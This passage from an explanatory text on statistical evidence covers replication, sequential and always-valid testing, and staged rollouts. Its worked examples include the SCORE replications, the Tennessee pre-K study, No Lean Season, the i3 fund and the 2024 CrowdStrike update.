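Checking whether the mechanism operated is more informative than telling a story about how it might have, because the check could come out either way. Suppose the reading programme is meant to work by getting pupils to read more at home. If 90% of working programmes increase home reading and only 30% of useless ones do, finding an increase triples the odds that the programme works. A district that was 58% confident in the programme would become about 80% confident. If home reading did not increase, its confidence would fall to about 16%.

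Even if a mechanism works as expected, it may not bring the expected benefit. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

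### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects using evidence to assign a probability that a claim is true. On her account, a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. The result must fit the claim, and the test must have had a high probability of giving a worse fit if the claim were false.

For the ten schools, the claim that the programme raises the chance of improving to more than 50% passes a fairly severe test. If the claim were false, there would be at least a 94.5% chance of fewer than eight schools improving. The severity is 83% for the claim that the programme raises the chance to more than 60%, and only 62% for the claim that it raises it to more than 70%. The result therefore supports a modest effect much better than a large one, and reporting only that the trial passed would leave this out.

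The publisher's twenty tries were not a severe test, because the best of them would have fallen short of eight improved schools only 32% of the time if the programme were useless. *Selection effects*, a page on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, makes the same point by contrasting a result's nominal significance level with its actual one.

The two accounts can disagree about the ministry's search through twenty different programmes. Given the base rate, the Bayesian still puts the chance that each passing programme works at 58%. A severe tester may point out that if none of the programmes worked, the search would still turn up at least one pass 68% of the time. The Bayesian's figure is more useful if the 10% base rate is reliable. If it is a guess, the severe tester's worry is reasonable, since one pass is about what twenty useless programmes would produce.

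Critics say that severe testing ignores base rates. If only one programme in a thousand worked, a programme that passed the ten-school trial would still have just a 1.2% chance of being one of them. Mayo answers with the example of a student who does well on a demanding set of tests but comes from a town where few people are ready for college. She thinks it would be wrong to discount his results because of where he comes from. Her example is persuasive about what the student has shown, but a college with one place left still has to estimate how likely he is to succeed. A district deciding whether to buy a reading programme needs the same kind of estimate, and severity alone doesn't provide it. Severity is most useful when people can't agree on a base rate, because they can still agree on how hard the test was to pass.

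## What does testing again over time reveal?

Suppose the reading programme passes its first trial, the district keeps it, and three years later the gains have disappeared. The first result may have been luck. The programme may have had a real effect that faded as the pupils got older. Or the effect may have depended on conditions that have since changed, such as having a trained librarian in every school.

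### Designs that separate the explanations

Following the original pupils doesn't show whether an early gap between the programme and control groups came from luck or from a real effect that faded, because the gap usually shrinks in both cases. To tell them apart, the district needs a replication, a new test of the same claim with new data.

| Explanation | New schools, old conditions | New schools, today's conditions | Original pupils, followed for years |
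|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | No early gain | No early gain | Gap usually disappears |
| Fading | Early gain | Early gain | Gap shrinks |
| Changed conditions | Early gain | No early gain | Gap may last |

If new schools show an early gain today, the effect is real but fades. If they don't, the district has to test the programme in schools where the old conditions still hold, such as those that kept their librarians.

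A withdrawal design removes the intervention and later restores it in the same cases. It suits effects that start and stop quickly. Suppose a patient with chronic pain takes a pill in four of eight weeks, chosen at random, and a placebo in the others. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks from eight, so if the pill does nothing, there is a 1.4% chance that she takes it in exactly the four least painful weeks. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the pill still works for her.

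Stopping a reading programme is a poor test of whether it worked, because pupils who have learnt to read don't forget when the lessons stop. Researchers also have to decide beforehand when a treatment will stop, because a patient who stops taking a pill when she feels best will probably feel worse soon afterwards anyway, through regression to the mean.

### The SCORE replications

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The work was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to examine the credibility of published social and behavioural science.

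The most common criterion for a successful replication is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated, or 55% of the claims counted individually. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

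The success rate depends heavily on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and found rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Criteria can give different results when, for example, an original study finds a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people and its replication finds 0.10 among 545, which are the median values in SCORE.

| Criterion | SCORE papers that passed | This example |
|---|---|---|
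| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 74.8% | Passes |
| The replication's estimate is in the range predicted from the original | 51% | Barely passes |
| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | 49% | Passes |
| The replication's estimate is inside the original's confidence interval | 39% | Fails |
| The original estimate is inside the replication's confidence interval | 28.6% | Fails |

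Combining the studies is a lenient test, because the original success counts toward the result. An effect that is real but much smaller than first reported would fail the last two criteria, which makes them strict. A district that only wants to know whether a programme has any effect can use the third criterion, but one that has budgeted for a particular gain also needs to know how large the effect is.

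### Why some decline is expected

Tyner and colleagues retested only positive results, which tend to be too high because they were selected for being high. Most of this selection probably happened before the team chose what to retest. They counted every result in a sample of 200 papers, and 90% of the 3,066 were already significant.

The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original estimates, but they could still miss real effects that were smaller. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people has only about 64% power, so it would miss the effect more than a third of the time.

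Luck in the original studies doesn't explain all the failures, though. In 9.7% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. If an effect doesn't exist, chance should produce a significant reversal only about 2.5% of the time. In some cases, the new study probably differed from the original in a way that mattered, or one of the two was flawed.

### What a failed replication proves

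One failure should lower confidence, but often by less than people expect. After one pass in the ten-school trial, the probability that the reading programme worked was 58%. Suppose it then fails the same trial in ten new schools. A working programme fails 32% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time, so the probability that the programme works falls to about 32%, still three times the 10% base rate.

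A failed replication can also mean that the new study tested a different claim. Tyner and colleagues consider a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example, and ask whether a replication should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on whether the original claim was about Obama or about sitting presidents, and reasonable researchers may disagree.

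Nor does a successful replication prove that the original explanation was right, since the new schools may also have hired reading assistants.

Reanalysing the old data is a different kind of check. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that other SCORE researchers reran the original analyses of 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them. This catches mistakes and missing information, but if the original result was due to chance in the sample, a faithful reanalysis will reproduce it.

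### Fade-out in Tennessee

Tennessee offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) follows 2,990 children who applied in 2009 and 2010 to 79 oversubscribed sites, where lotteries decided who got an offer. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, individual tests of about a third of the children showed clear gains, especially in early literacy.

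Most of the gains had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. In third grade, the children who had attended scored lower than the others on state tests, and the gaps in maths and science were significant. By sixth grade they were further behind, and the gap in reading was also significant. They also had more disciplinary offences, and 11.7% of them were in special education, compared with 8.4% of those who hadn't attended. The two groups were about equally likely to have repeated a grade.

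The early gain was probably real. Long follow-up can't provide fresh evidence of that, but a separate study did. It compared Tennessee children who had just finished pre-kindergarten with slightly younger ones about to start, and also found gains, similar to those in more than a dozen other states.

The advantage may have faded because pre-kindergarten classes concentrate on skills that children can fully master, such as naming the 26 letters, and other children learn these in kindergarten. That would explain why the gap closed, but not why the children who had attended fell behind. Durkin and colleagues suggest that large classes, where adults control four-year-olds' behaviour, may hinder the development of self-control, but they acknowledge that this is speculative. Differences in later schooling don't seem to be the explanation, since the two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar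 quality.

When the researchers filled in missing data statistically, the test results changed little, but the differences in special education and major disciplinary offences shrank and were no longer significant. Among the non-attending children whose parents gave interviews, about a third had gone to another preschool or childcare centre, so the comparison isn't with staying at home.

A programme may change before a long follow-up is finished. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the earlier findings contributed to a 2016 state law meant to raise the programme's quality. The children in the trial had started at least five years earlier, so only a new cohort can show how well the current version works.

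Test scores may also miss later benefits. Durkin and colleagues describe research on Head Start, the federal preschool programme, which compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986. Those who had attended did better as adults, even though their advantage in test scores had faded. Other researchers followed the same people for longer and found smaller adult benefits. They also found that people who had attended Head Start more recently were less likely to be working or studying than their siblings.

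The longer follow-up suggests fading, and the newer children's results suggest that conditions had changed, perhaps because the alternatives to Head Start had improved. But parents chose which child to send, so neither comparison is as reliable as a lottery. (JOBSTART's failed replication, which did use lotteries, also seems to have involved changed conditions.)

### Novelty effects in online experiments

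An online experiment can show fade-out within weeks. One cause is a novelty effect, in which people respond to a change because it is new. Suppose a shop shows half its visitors a redesigned button, and their clicks exceed the other half's by 6% in the first week, 3% in the second, 2% in the third and 1% in the fourth. The average gain is 3%, three times what the shop can expect if the effect settles at 1%.

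The decline could also have another cause, such as the end of the holiday season. To find out, the shop can show the button to a new random group in the fifth week, with its own control group. If clicks in the new group also rise by 6% at first, the effect wears off as people get used to the button. If they rise by only 1%, either conditions have changed or the first week was lucky.

Some improvements look like failures at first. Regular visitors may dislike a new menu until they learn where everything is, so a shop that judges it after three days may reject a change that would have helped. The shop could look at first-time visitors, who aren't used to the old menu, but they may differ from regular customers in other ways.

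### Why watching results as they arrive misleads

Repeated testing helps when each test uses new data, but repeatedly testing the same growing dataset makes a false success more likely. Suppose an evaluator tests a useless programme at the 5% level each time another fifth of the data arrives, and stops as soon as the result is significant. The chance of a false success is about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but each test includes the data from the previous ones. With ten tests the chance is about 19%, and with unlimited tests a false success is eventually certain.

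This happens because a running average wanders, especially early on. The evaluator who stops at a high point never sees it come back down.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, who analysed the returning aircraft, also devised a test that allows a look after every case. The evaluator chooses α, the acceptable chance of passing a useless programme, and β, the acceptable chance of missing a working one. After each case, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio and follows this rule:

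- stop and accept the programme if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- stop and reject it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, test another case

If α is 5% and β is 20%, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. In the ten-school example, where each improvement multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and each failure by 0.4, six improvements in a row raise it to 16.8, and the programme passes. If the first two schools fail to improve, the ratio falls to 0.16 and the trial ends. Eight improvements out of ten give a ratio of 6.9, so a district that hadn't already stopped would need to test another school.

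The thresholds are approximate because the ratio jumps past them instead of landing on them. In this example the real error rates are about 5% and 14%. A fixed-size trial with similar error rates would need 18 schools, while Wald's test needs about 8 on average if the programme is useless and 11 if it works. This saving depends on results arriving one at a time, so there would be none if every school reported in the same week.

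### Alpha spending

In medical trials, researchers more often look at the data a few times. The trial's designers divide the 5% chance of a false positive among the looks. For example, they might allot 1% to each of five equally spaced looks. To pass the first, an estimate must be at least 2.58 standard errors from zero. The threshold for the second is only 2.49, because some of the useless treatments that would pass it have already passed the first. Software calculates the remaining thresholds in the same way.

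Two older rules give fixed thresholds for five equally spaced looks at the data, and both keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Spending plans can approximate either rule.

| Look | Pocock rule | O'Brien–Fleming rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 standard errors | 4.56 standard errors |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes early stopping very difficult but leaves the final threshold close to the usual 1.96. The Pocock rule makes early stopping easier but raises the final threshold further. A spending plan lets the designers add or move a look, as long as they don't do so because of the results.

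### Always-valid methods

Companies that run online experiments often want to check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason. Always-valid methods allow this. They rely on the fact that a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20.

If the reading programme is useless, its likelihood ratio behaves like that gambler's money. Each school multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so on average it stays the same. The district can therefore check the ratio after every school and declare success if it ever reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the first seven schools all improved, the ratio would pass 20.

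If the district does not know how effective a working programme would be, it can calculate the ratio for several possible improvement rates, such as 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and use the average, which is still a fair bet. Eight improvements in ten give an average of 4.8, well below 20.

For averages from large samples, the usual version of this method declares an effect when the estimate is at least this many standard errors from zero:

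threshold = √[2(1 + k)/k × ln(√(1 + k)/α)]

Here k is the number of cases so far divided by a planning number chosen in advance. With α at 5%, the threshold is lowest when k is about 8, so the planning number should be about an eighth of the number of cases at which the company expects to decide. Even then, the threshold is 3.0 instead of 1.96, so a company that wants to be able to stop at any time needs about 2.4 times as many cases to get an equally narrow range of plausible effects.

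### Do trials stopped early exaggerate benefits?

All these rules limit false alarms, but none prevents the estimate from being too high when a trial stops. Suppose a trial has five looks and the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error that the full trial would have, which gives a test without early looks about 80% power. At the first look, the standard error is 2.24 times as large as at the end. Under the Pocock rule, the trial can stop there only if the estimate is at least 1.9 times the true effect. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which rarely stops a trial that early, the estimate has to be at least 3.6 times the true effect.

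*Problems of stopping trials early* (Guyatt, Briel and colleagues, 2012) traces the warning about stopping early to a 1989 simulation by Pocock and Hughes. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) used real trials, comparing 91 that were stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions but were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would typically show a 43% reduction.

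The exaggeration was greatest in trials that recorded few events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 in stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 in those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 in those with more than 500. Once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the exaggeration.

Several groups of statisticians objected. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that the comparison was circular. A trial stops early because its results are good, so grouping trials by whether they stopped early partly groups them by their results. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that the right remedy was averaging all the trials of a treatment, and that leaving out those stopped early would create bias.

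Bassler and colleagues had also compared the stopped trials with the average of all trials, including the stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. In their reply to the critics, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori conceded that neither comparison was perfect. The 0.71 probably overstates the exaggeration, because the benchmark leaves out trials that did well enough to stop. The 0.85 probably understates it, because the stopped trials raise the benchmark, especially if unsuccessful trials went unpublished. A true risk reduction of 20% would look like 43% with a ratio of 0.71, or 32% with a ratio of 0.85.

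The critics were right that a reviewer with access to every trial should include those that stopped early. But a doctor often has only one trial to go on, and if it stopped early with few events, its estimate is likely to be too high. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted this and recommended correcting the estimate with existing statistical methods. They did not think a modest exaggeration justified continuing a trial when the treatment was clearly saving lives.

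## How does a staged rollout separate real effects from chance?

A staged rollout extends a programme in steps after it has passed a trial or two, with a decision after each step about whether to continue. This limits the harm if the programme fails, and can also produce evidence about whether it works.

A staged rollout limits harm even if nobody measures the programme's effect. If a reading programme's software deletes pupils' records, a district that started with ten schools has to restore records for ten schools instead of two hundred. But the district notices this failure only because it is obvious. If the programme is merely useless, some of the first ten schools will improve anyway, and the district will probably continue the rollout.

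To learn whether the programme caused the improvement, the district has to compare the early schools with schools that are still waiting. It also has to draw lots to decide which schools wait, instead of letting the most enthusiastic head teachers go first.

### Twelve schools in four waves

The standard design for a staged rollout is the stepped-wedge trial. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) describes groups such as schools or clinics switching to the intervention in random order, at times fixed in advance, until all of them have it. The design suits officials who, like the road authorities, are unwilling to leave any site permanently untreated.

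Suppose twelve schools start the programme in four waves of three, with one wave each term beginning in the second term. The programme adds 3 points to a school's reading score, and scores are also rising by 2 points a term for other reasons.

| Term | Schools with the programme | Their average score | Schools waiting | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 12 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 55 | 9 | 52 |
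| 3 | 6 | 57 | 6 | 54 |
| 4 | 9 | 59 | 3 | 56 |
| 5 | 12 | 61 | 0 | – |

Scores with the programme average 59 and scores without it average 52, so the programme appears to add 7 points. The scores with it come from later terms, so even a useless programme would appear to add 4. *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (2026) reports that evaluators should adjust for calendar time in these trials whether or not the trend is statistically significant.

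Comparing schools within the same term removes the trend and gives the correct answer of 3 points in terms 2, 3 and 4. Terms 1 and 5 offer no such comparison, because all twelve schools are in the same position. In practice, evaluators usually fit a model such as

score = school's usual level + allowance for the term + effect × programme + random error

where "programme" is 1 if the school has started and 0 if it hasn't.

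As with the twenty schools, the evaluator can use the lottery to work out how much luck could explain. There are 369,600 ways to divide twelve schools into four ordered waves of three. The evaluator calculates the estimate each division would have given if the programme did nothing, then compares the actual estimate with these.

Counting pupils instead of schools would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, testing 100 pupils from each school divides the effective sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 1,200 pupils tested in a term then provide about as much information as 110 unrelated pupils would.

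The model above also assumes that the effect is the same however long a school has had the programme. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows that the estimate can be biased when this assumption is wrong. Suppose the programme adds 1 point in a school's first term and 3 points from its second term on. Between terms 2 and 3, the second wave of schools starts the programme and gains 1 point beyond the trend, while the first wave gains another 2. The model uses the first wave as part of the comparison for the second because the first wave's status hasn't changed. In that comparison, the programme seems to have an effect of −1 point. Researchers can correct this by estimating a separate effect for each length of use.

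Evaluators sometimes exclude data from the school terms when teachers are still being trained, an option that *Model-robust standardization in stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2025) sets out formally. The estimate then describes the effect of the programme once it is running properly. A district that wants to know how the whole change, including the training period, will affect its pupils should keep those terms in.

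Spillovers are harder to correct. If teachers at waiting schools borrow the lesson plans and their pupils gain 1 point, the estimated effect falls from 3 points to 2. If the programme schools hire the waiting schools' best reading teachers and scores at the waiting schools drop by 1 point, the estimate rises to 4. The evaluator can detect either problem by comparing waiting schools near the programme with those far from it.

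### Setting the gates

A gate is a rule, fixed beforehand, that determines whether a rollout moves to its next stage. Suppose the district requires at least eight of ten schools to improve at the first gate, and at least eight of ten new schools at the second. A useless programme passes each gate 5.5% of the time and a working one 67.8% of the time. Requiring both gates reduces the share of useless programmes that pass to 0.3%, but it also reduces the share of working ones to 46%. A third such gate would reduce the share of working programmes that pass to 31%.

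Making the second stage larger works better than repeating a small one. If the second stage has fifty schools and at least 33 must improve to pass the gate, a useless programme passes about 2% of the time and a working one over 99%. The share of schools that improve varies less in a bigger group, so the gate, at 66%, is more than two standard errors from both the 50% expected of a useless programme and the 80% expected of a working one.

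| First gate | Second gate | Useless programmes that reach stage two | Useless programmes that pass both | Working programmes that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 0.3% | 46% |
| 8 of 10 | 33 of 50 | 5.5% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 6 of 10 | 33 of 50 | 38% | 0.6% | 96% |

With the larger second stage, nearly all the working programmes that fail do so at the first gate. Lowering that gate to six of ten saves most of them, but it also lets 38% of useless programmes go on to fifty more schools. This is acceptable if a useless programme only wastes some money, but not if it could do damage. It is therefore sensible to use the first gate mainly to check for harm, and to test for benefit at a later stage with enough schools to detect it.

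These figures assume an ordinary year. In a good year that raised every school's chance of improving from 50% to 70%, a useless programme would pass a gate of 33 out of 50 schools about 78% of the time, and a gate of eight out of ten about 38% of the time. A larger stage doesn't protect against a good year, so the gate should depend on how much better the programme schools do than the waiting ones. If the district pools the results of all the stages so far at each gate, it is testing a growing dataset repeatedly and needs stricter thresholds, as in a medical trial.

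### No Lean Season

In the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce and food is expensive in the weeks before the main rice harvest. Many poor households send someone to work elsewhere for a few months, but others can't afford the journey. In 2008, researchers offered households grants or interest-free loans of about $9 on condition that someone migrated. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) reports that 58% of these households sent a migrant, compared with 36% of households that got no offer, and that the households consumed 550 to 700 more calories per person per day. Evidence Action, an American charity, later based its No Lean Season programme on this result.

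| Year | Share of eligible households offered money in each village | Effect on migration |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14% | +22 percentage points |
| 2013 | 10% or 35% | No clear effect (unpublished) |
| 2014 | 14% | +25 |
| 2014 | 70% | +40 |
| 2017, original districts | All | +4 (not significant) |
| 2018, original districts | All | +12 |
| 2018, new districts | All | None found |

GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017) notes that the researchers regarded the 2013 trial as a failure, possibly because of political unrest that year. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, put No Lean Season on its list of top charities in November 2017. It started from the highest result, 40 points in 2014, because the version tested that year was most like the programme at scale. It then guessed that 80% of the effect, about 32 points, would remain.

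The programme had already grown quickly, from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, according to an article posted by NCF, a charitable foundation. (The 2017 figure is 734 in later research.) The number of households offered loans rose from 16,268 to 158,155.

Evidence Action and its research partners built a randomised trial into this expansion. A local microfinance organisation delivered the loans through its branches, and the researchers randomly chose which branches would take part. Around each of those branches, they randomly chose a cluster of villages to receive offers but left out one village in the middle. They could then compare four groups: villages with offers, the untreated village in each cluster, untreated villages elsewhere in the same branch's area, and villages served by branches that made no offers.

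In *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*, Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018) published preliminary results that showed no effect on migration, calorie intake, food spending or income. They considered several explanations but warned that the evidence for all of them was weak, because they had thought of the explanations only after seeing the results.

- The programme had relaxed its eligibility rules. However, the results were no better among households that would have qualified under the old rules.
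- Loan officers may have concentrated on people who would have migrated anyway, perhaps because they had targets for the number of loans.
- Some borrowers may have taken the money and only said that they had migrated.
- Severe flooding may have made 2017 an unusual year.
- The effect at scale may really have been small, because conditions had changed, because the pilot villages were especially receptive, or because the programme harmed households without loans.

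GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that GiveWell responded by cutting its forecast from 80% of the best earlier result to 40%, which halved the estimated cost-effectiveness, and removing the programme from its list of top charities. The new forecast was still about 16 points, more than the programme achieved in either year at scale.

Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019, before the results of the 2018 trial were available. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons: the 2017 result and the end of its partnership with the local organisation after allegations of financial impropriety. Investigators could not corroborate a claim of bribery. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one to two years, and Evidence Action thought it had better uses for the effort. It did not conclude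 that paying for seasonal migration was ineffective.

### Whom the loan officers chose

The best evidence on what went wrong came later, in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary draft by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023). It divides households into those that would migrate without a loan, those that would migrate only with one, and those that would never migrate. Nearly all the benefit goes to households that need the loan to leave. But loan officers can't tell which households these are, and it is easier to give loans to people who already plan to migrate.

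In 2017, 85% of officers had a target for the number of loans, and most hit it almost exactly. Lending stopped near the planned total of 40,000, although many more households had accepted an offer. In 2018 the programme dropped the targets and made nearly 90,000 loans. Even so, only about half of the eligible households in the programme villages remembered an offer. The households most likely to remember one had characteristics, such as a history of migration, that made them likely to migrate anyway. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have migrated without a loan as into those that needed one to migrate.

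If 22% of households would migrate only with a loan, as in 2008, and officers reached about half of them, the effect would be about 11 points, close to the 12 points found in the original districts in 2018. That match depends on using 2008 as the benchmark. The 2014 villages where most households got an offer were more like the expanded programme, and the effect there was 40 points, so using them as the benchmark would leave more of the decline unexplained. Households' memory of an offer is also an imperfect measure of officers' effort, because someone already planning a trip may pay more attention to an offer of bus fare.

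The officers' choices also do not explain why the loans had no effect in the new districts. The share of households that remembered an offer, their migration histories and their incomes were all similar there. Something the surveys did not measure must have differed.

The evidence gave less support to other explanations. The 2018 summary had reported signs that the programme reduced migration in nearby villages without offers, but the fuller analysis showed a small increase. Changes in the population since 2008, such as greater wealth, also explained little of the decline.

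In both 2008 and 2018, about 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated. Without control villages, the organisers would have wrongly concluded from the loan records that the programme was working as well as ever.

### Why real effects shrink at scale

The winner's curse alone can make a promising pilot look worse in a larger trial, but real effects can shrink as well. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the usual explanations, drawing on work by the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List, the surgeon Dana Suskind and others:

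- The delivery changes. A small team that supervised every household gives way to hundreds of staff with their own incentives.
- The people change. Pilots often start where need or enthusiasm is greatest, and later stages reach people who benefit less.
- The programme affects its surroundings. If thousands of extra migrants arrive in a city, wages there may fall, even though a few hundred made no difference.

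Delivery can suffer when a programme expands, even if its design stays the same. In *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) point out that a bigger programme needs new management, which can by itself limit the programme's effect. Politics can also interfere. A charity in Kenya had raised pupils' test scores by hiring teachers on fixed-term contracts, and the government then adopted the idea nationally. After a backlash, the government promised the new teachers the same kind of union representation as ordinary teachers. An evaluation found that the reform had no effect, The Economist reports in *More is less*.

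Separating these explanations is easier if each stage changes only a few things. No Lean Season relaxed its eligibility rules, offered loans to whole villages, gave loan officers more freedom and moved into six new districts while growing almost tenfold. Because the researchers had randomized separately within each district, they could compare old districts with new ones, but they had no such comparison for how loan officers worked. An intermediate stage could have kept the old districts and rules while randomly giving some branches loan targets and others closer supervision. It would also have exposed far fewer households to a version that hardly worked.

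### Investing in Innovation

The US Department of Education built a similar progression into its Investing in Innovation Fund (i3), which awarded $1.4 billion through 172 grants in three tiers between 2010 and 2016. Development grants paid for local tests of new ideas with little or no evidence. Validation grants paid for regional or national tests of strategies with some evidence of success. Scale-up grants, the largest, paid for national expansion of strategies with the strongest evidence. Every grant had to fund an independent evaluation.

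The final report, *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024), covers the 148 grants whose evaluations were finished in time. It counts a strategy as successful if its evaluation found at least one statistically significant benefit for students and no significant harm.

| Tier | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
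| Scale-up | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Validation | 19 of 40 | 48% |
| Development | 15 of 99 | 15% |
| All | 39 of 148 | 26% |

The tiers did predict success, but less strongly than the table suggests. Evaluations that fell below the department's research standards could not count as successes, and nearly all of those evaluations were in the Development tier. Without them, the Development tier's success rate rises to somewhat under a quarter, compared with about half for the two upper tiers combined. The upper-tier trials were probably also larger, which would have made them more likely to detect an effect of the same size.

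The table is not good evidence that Scale-up strategies were better than Validation ones. With one fewer success, the Scale-up rate would have been 44%, below the Validation rate. About two thirds of the Scale-up evaluations also left out many of the schools, teachers or students that got the strategy, often without explaining why, so their results may not describe the effect at full scale.

About half of the strategies with earlier evidence still failed to produce a clear benefit. Poor delivery can't explain all the failures in the fund, because 101 strategies were delivered adequately and only 39 succeeded, so at least 62 adequately delivered strategies did not count as successes. Some of these may have had effects too small for the evaluation to detect. But strategies with an earlier success were about twice as likely to succeed as those without one, even after excluding the weak evaluations.

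### The CrowdStrike update

Software companies often release updates in stages. They send a new version to a small share of computers, called the canary group, and continue only if those computers keep working. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world without staging the release. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

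CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review*, published five days later, explains why the company expected the update to be safe. The update was a small file that the company's software used to recognise a new kind of attack. CrowdStrike stress-tested this type of file in March, then released four of them between March and April without trouble. In July it relied on that test, those four successes and an automatic checker, which had a bug and passed the faulty file.

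The company's later root cause analysis shows how little the four successes had proved. The new type of file had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare them with. In the earlier files, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches any value, so the software never looked for the missing one. One of the July files required a comparison in that field, so the software tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

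The flaw had been present all along, but it could not have made any of the first four files fail. Their success was equally likely with or without the flaw, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the four releases provided no evidence that the flaw was absent. Forty more files with wildcards would not have provided any either.

A canary stage would have caught the problem even if nobody had anticipated it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to a random 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped there. As with the bead in the child's nose, the change would have been so sudden that a control group would have added little. Random selection would still have been useful, because a company's own test machines may not have the same settings as its customers' machines.

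CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main software, and many stayed one or two versions behind. Those settings didn't apply to the small files, which went to everyone at once to protect customers from new attacks as soon as possible. After the crash, the company promised to release these files in stages as well, starting with a canary group, and to give customers more control over when they received them.

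## When does further testing cost more than it saves?

CrowdStrike had a real reason for skipping a staged release, because delay can also do harm. A test costs money, and people who might have benefited go without while it runs. Whether the test is worth running depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. The expected improvement is called the value of information.

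### Scaling now or testing again

The reading programme has passed one ten-school trial, which left the district 58% confident that it works. Suppose that adopting it gains $10,000 per school if it works and loses $8,000 if it doesn't. In thousands of dollars per school, adopting it everywhere now is worth

0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 8 ≈ 2.4

The district could instead run a second ten-school trial and adopt the programme only if it passes again. At the earlier pass rates of 67.8% for a working programme and 5.5% for a useless one, this plan is worth

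0.58 × 0.678 × 10 − 0.42 × 0.055 × 8 ≈ 3.7

Testing is better unless the delay loses more than about 35% of that value. If the programme would last ten years and the trial takes one, the district loses about 10% and should test. If a new curriculum will replace the programme in two years, the trial takes up half of that time, so the district should adopt the programme now.

The trial also has a fixed cost. Before subtracting any loss from delay, the trial improves the decision by $1,300 per school, or about $260,000 in a district of 200 schools and $26,000 in a district of 20. A trial that costs $100,000 could make sense in the first district but not in the second.

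A test is worth something only if its result could change what the district does. Adopting the programme makes sense when belief in it exceeds

break-even belief = loss / (gain + loss) = 8/18 ≈ 44%

A second trial can change the decision, because a failure would lower the district's confidence in the programme from 58% to about 32%. But if the district had started out more than 70% confident, one failure would have left its confidence above 44%. The trial would have been a waste because the district would have adopted the programme either way.

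The value of testing also depends on the pass mark. If seven of the ten new schools improve, the programme fails the trial even though the district's belief rises to 70%, well above break-even. Lowering the pass mark to seven raises the value of testing from 3.7 to 4.5, because the stricter mark rejects too many working programmes for these stakes.

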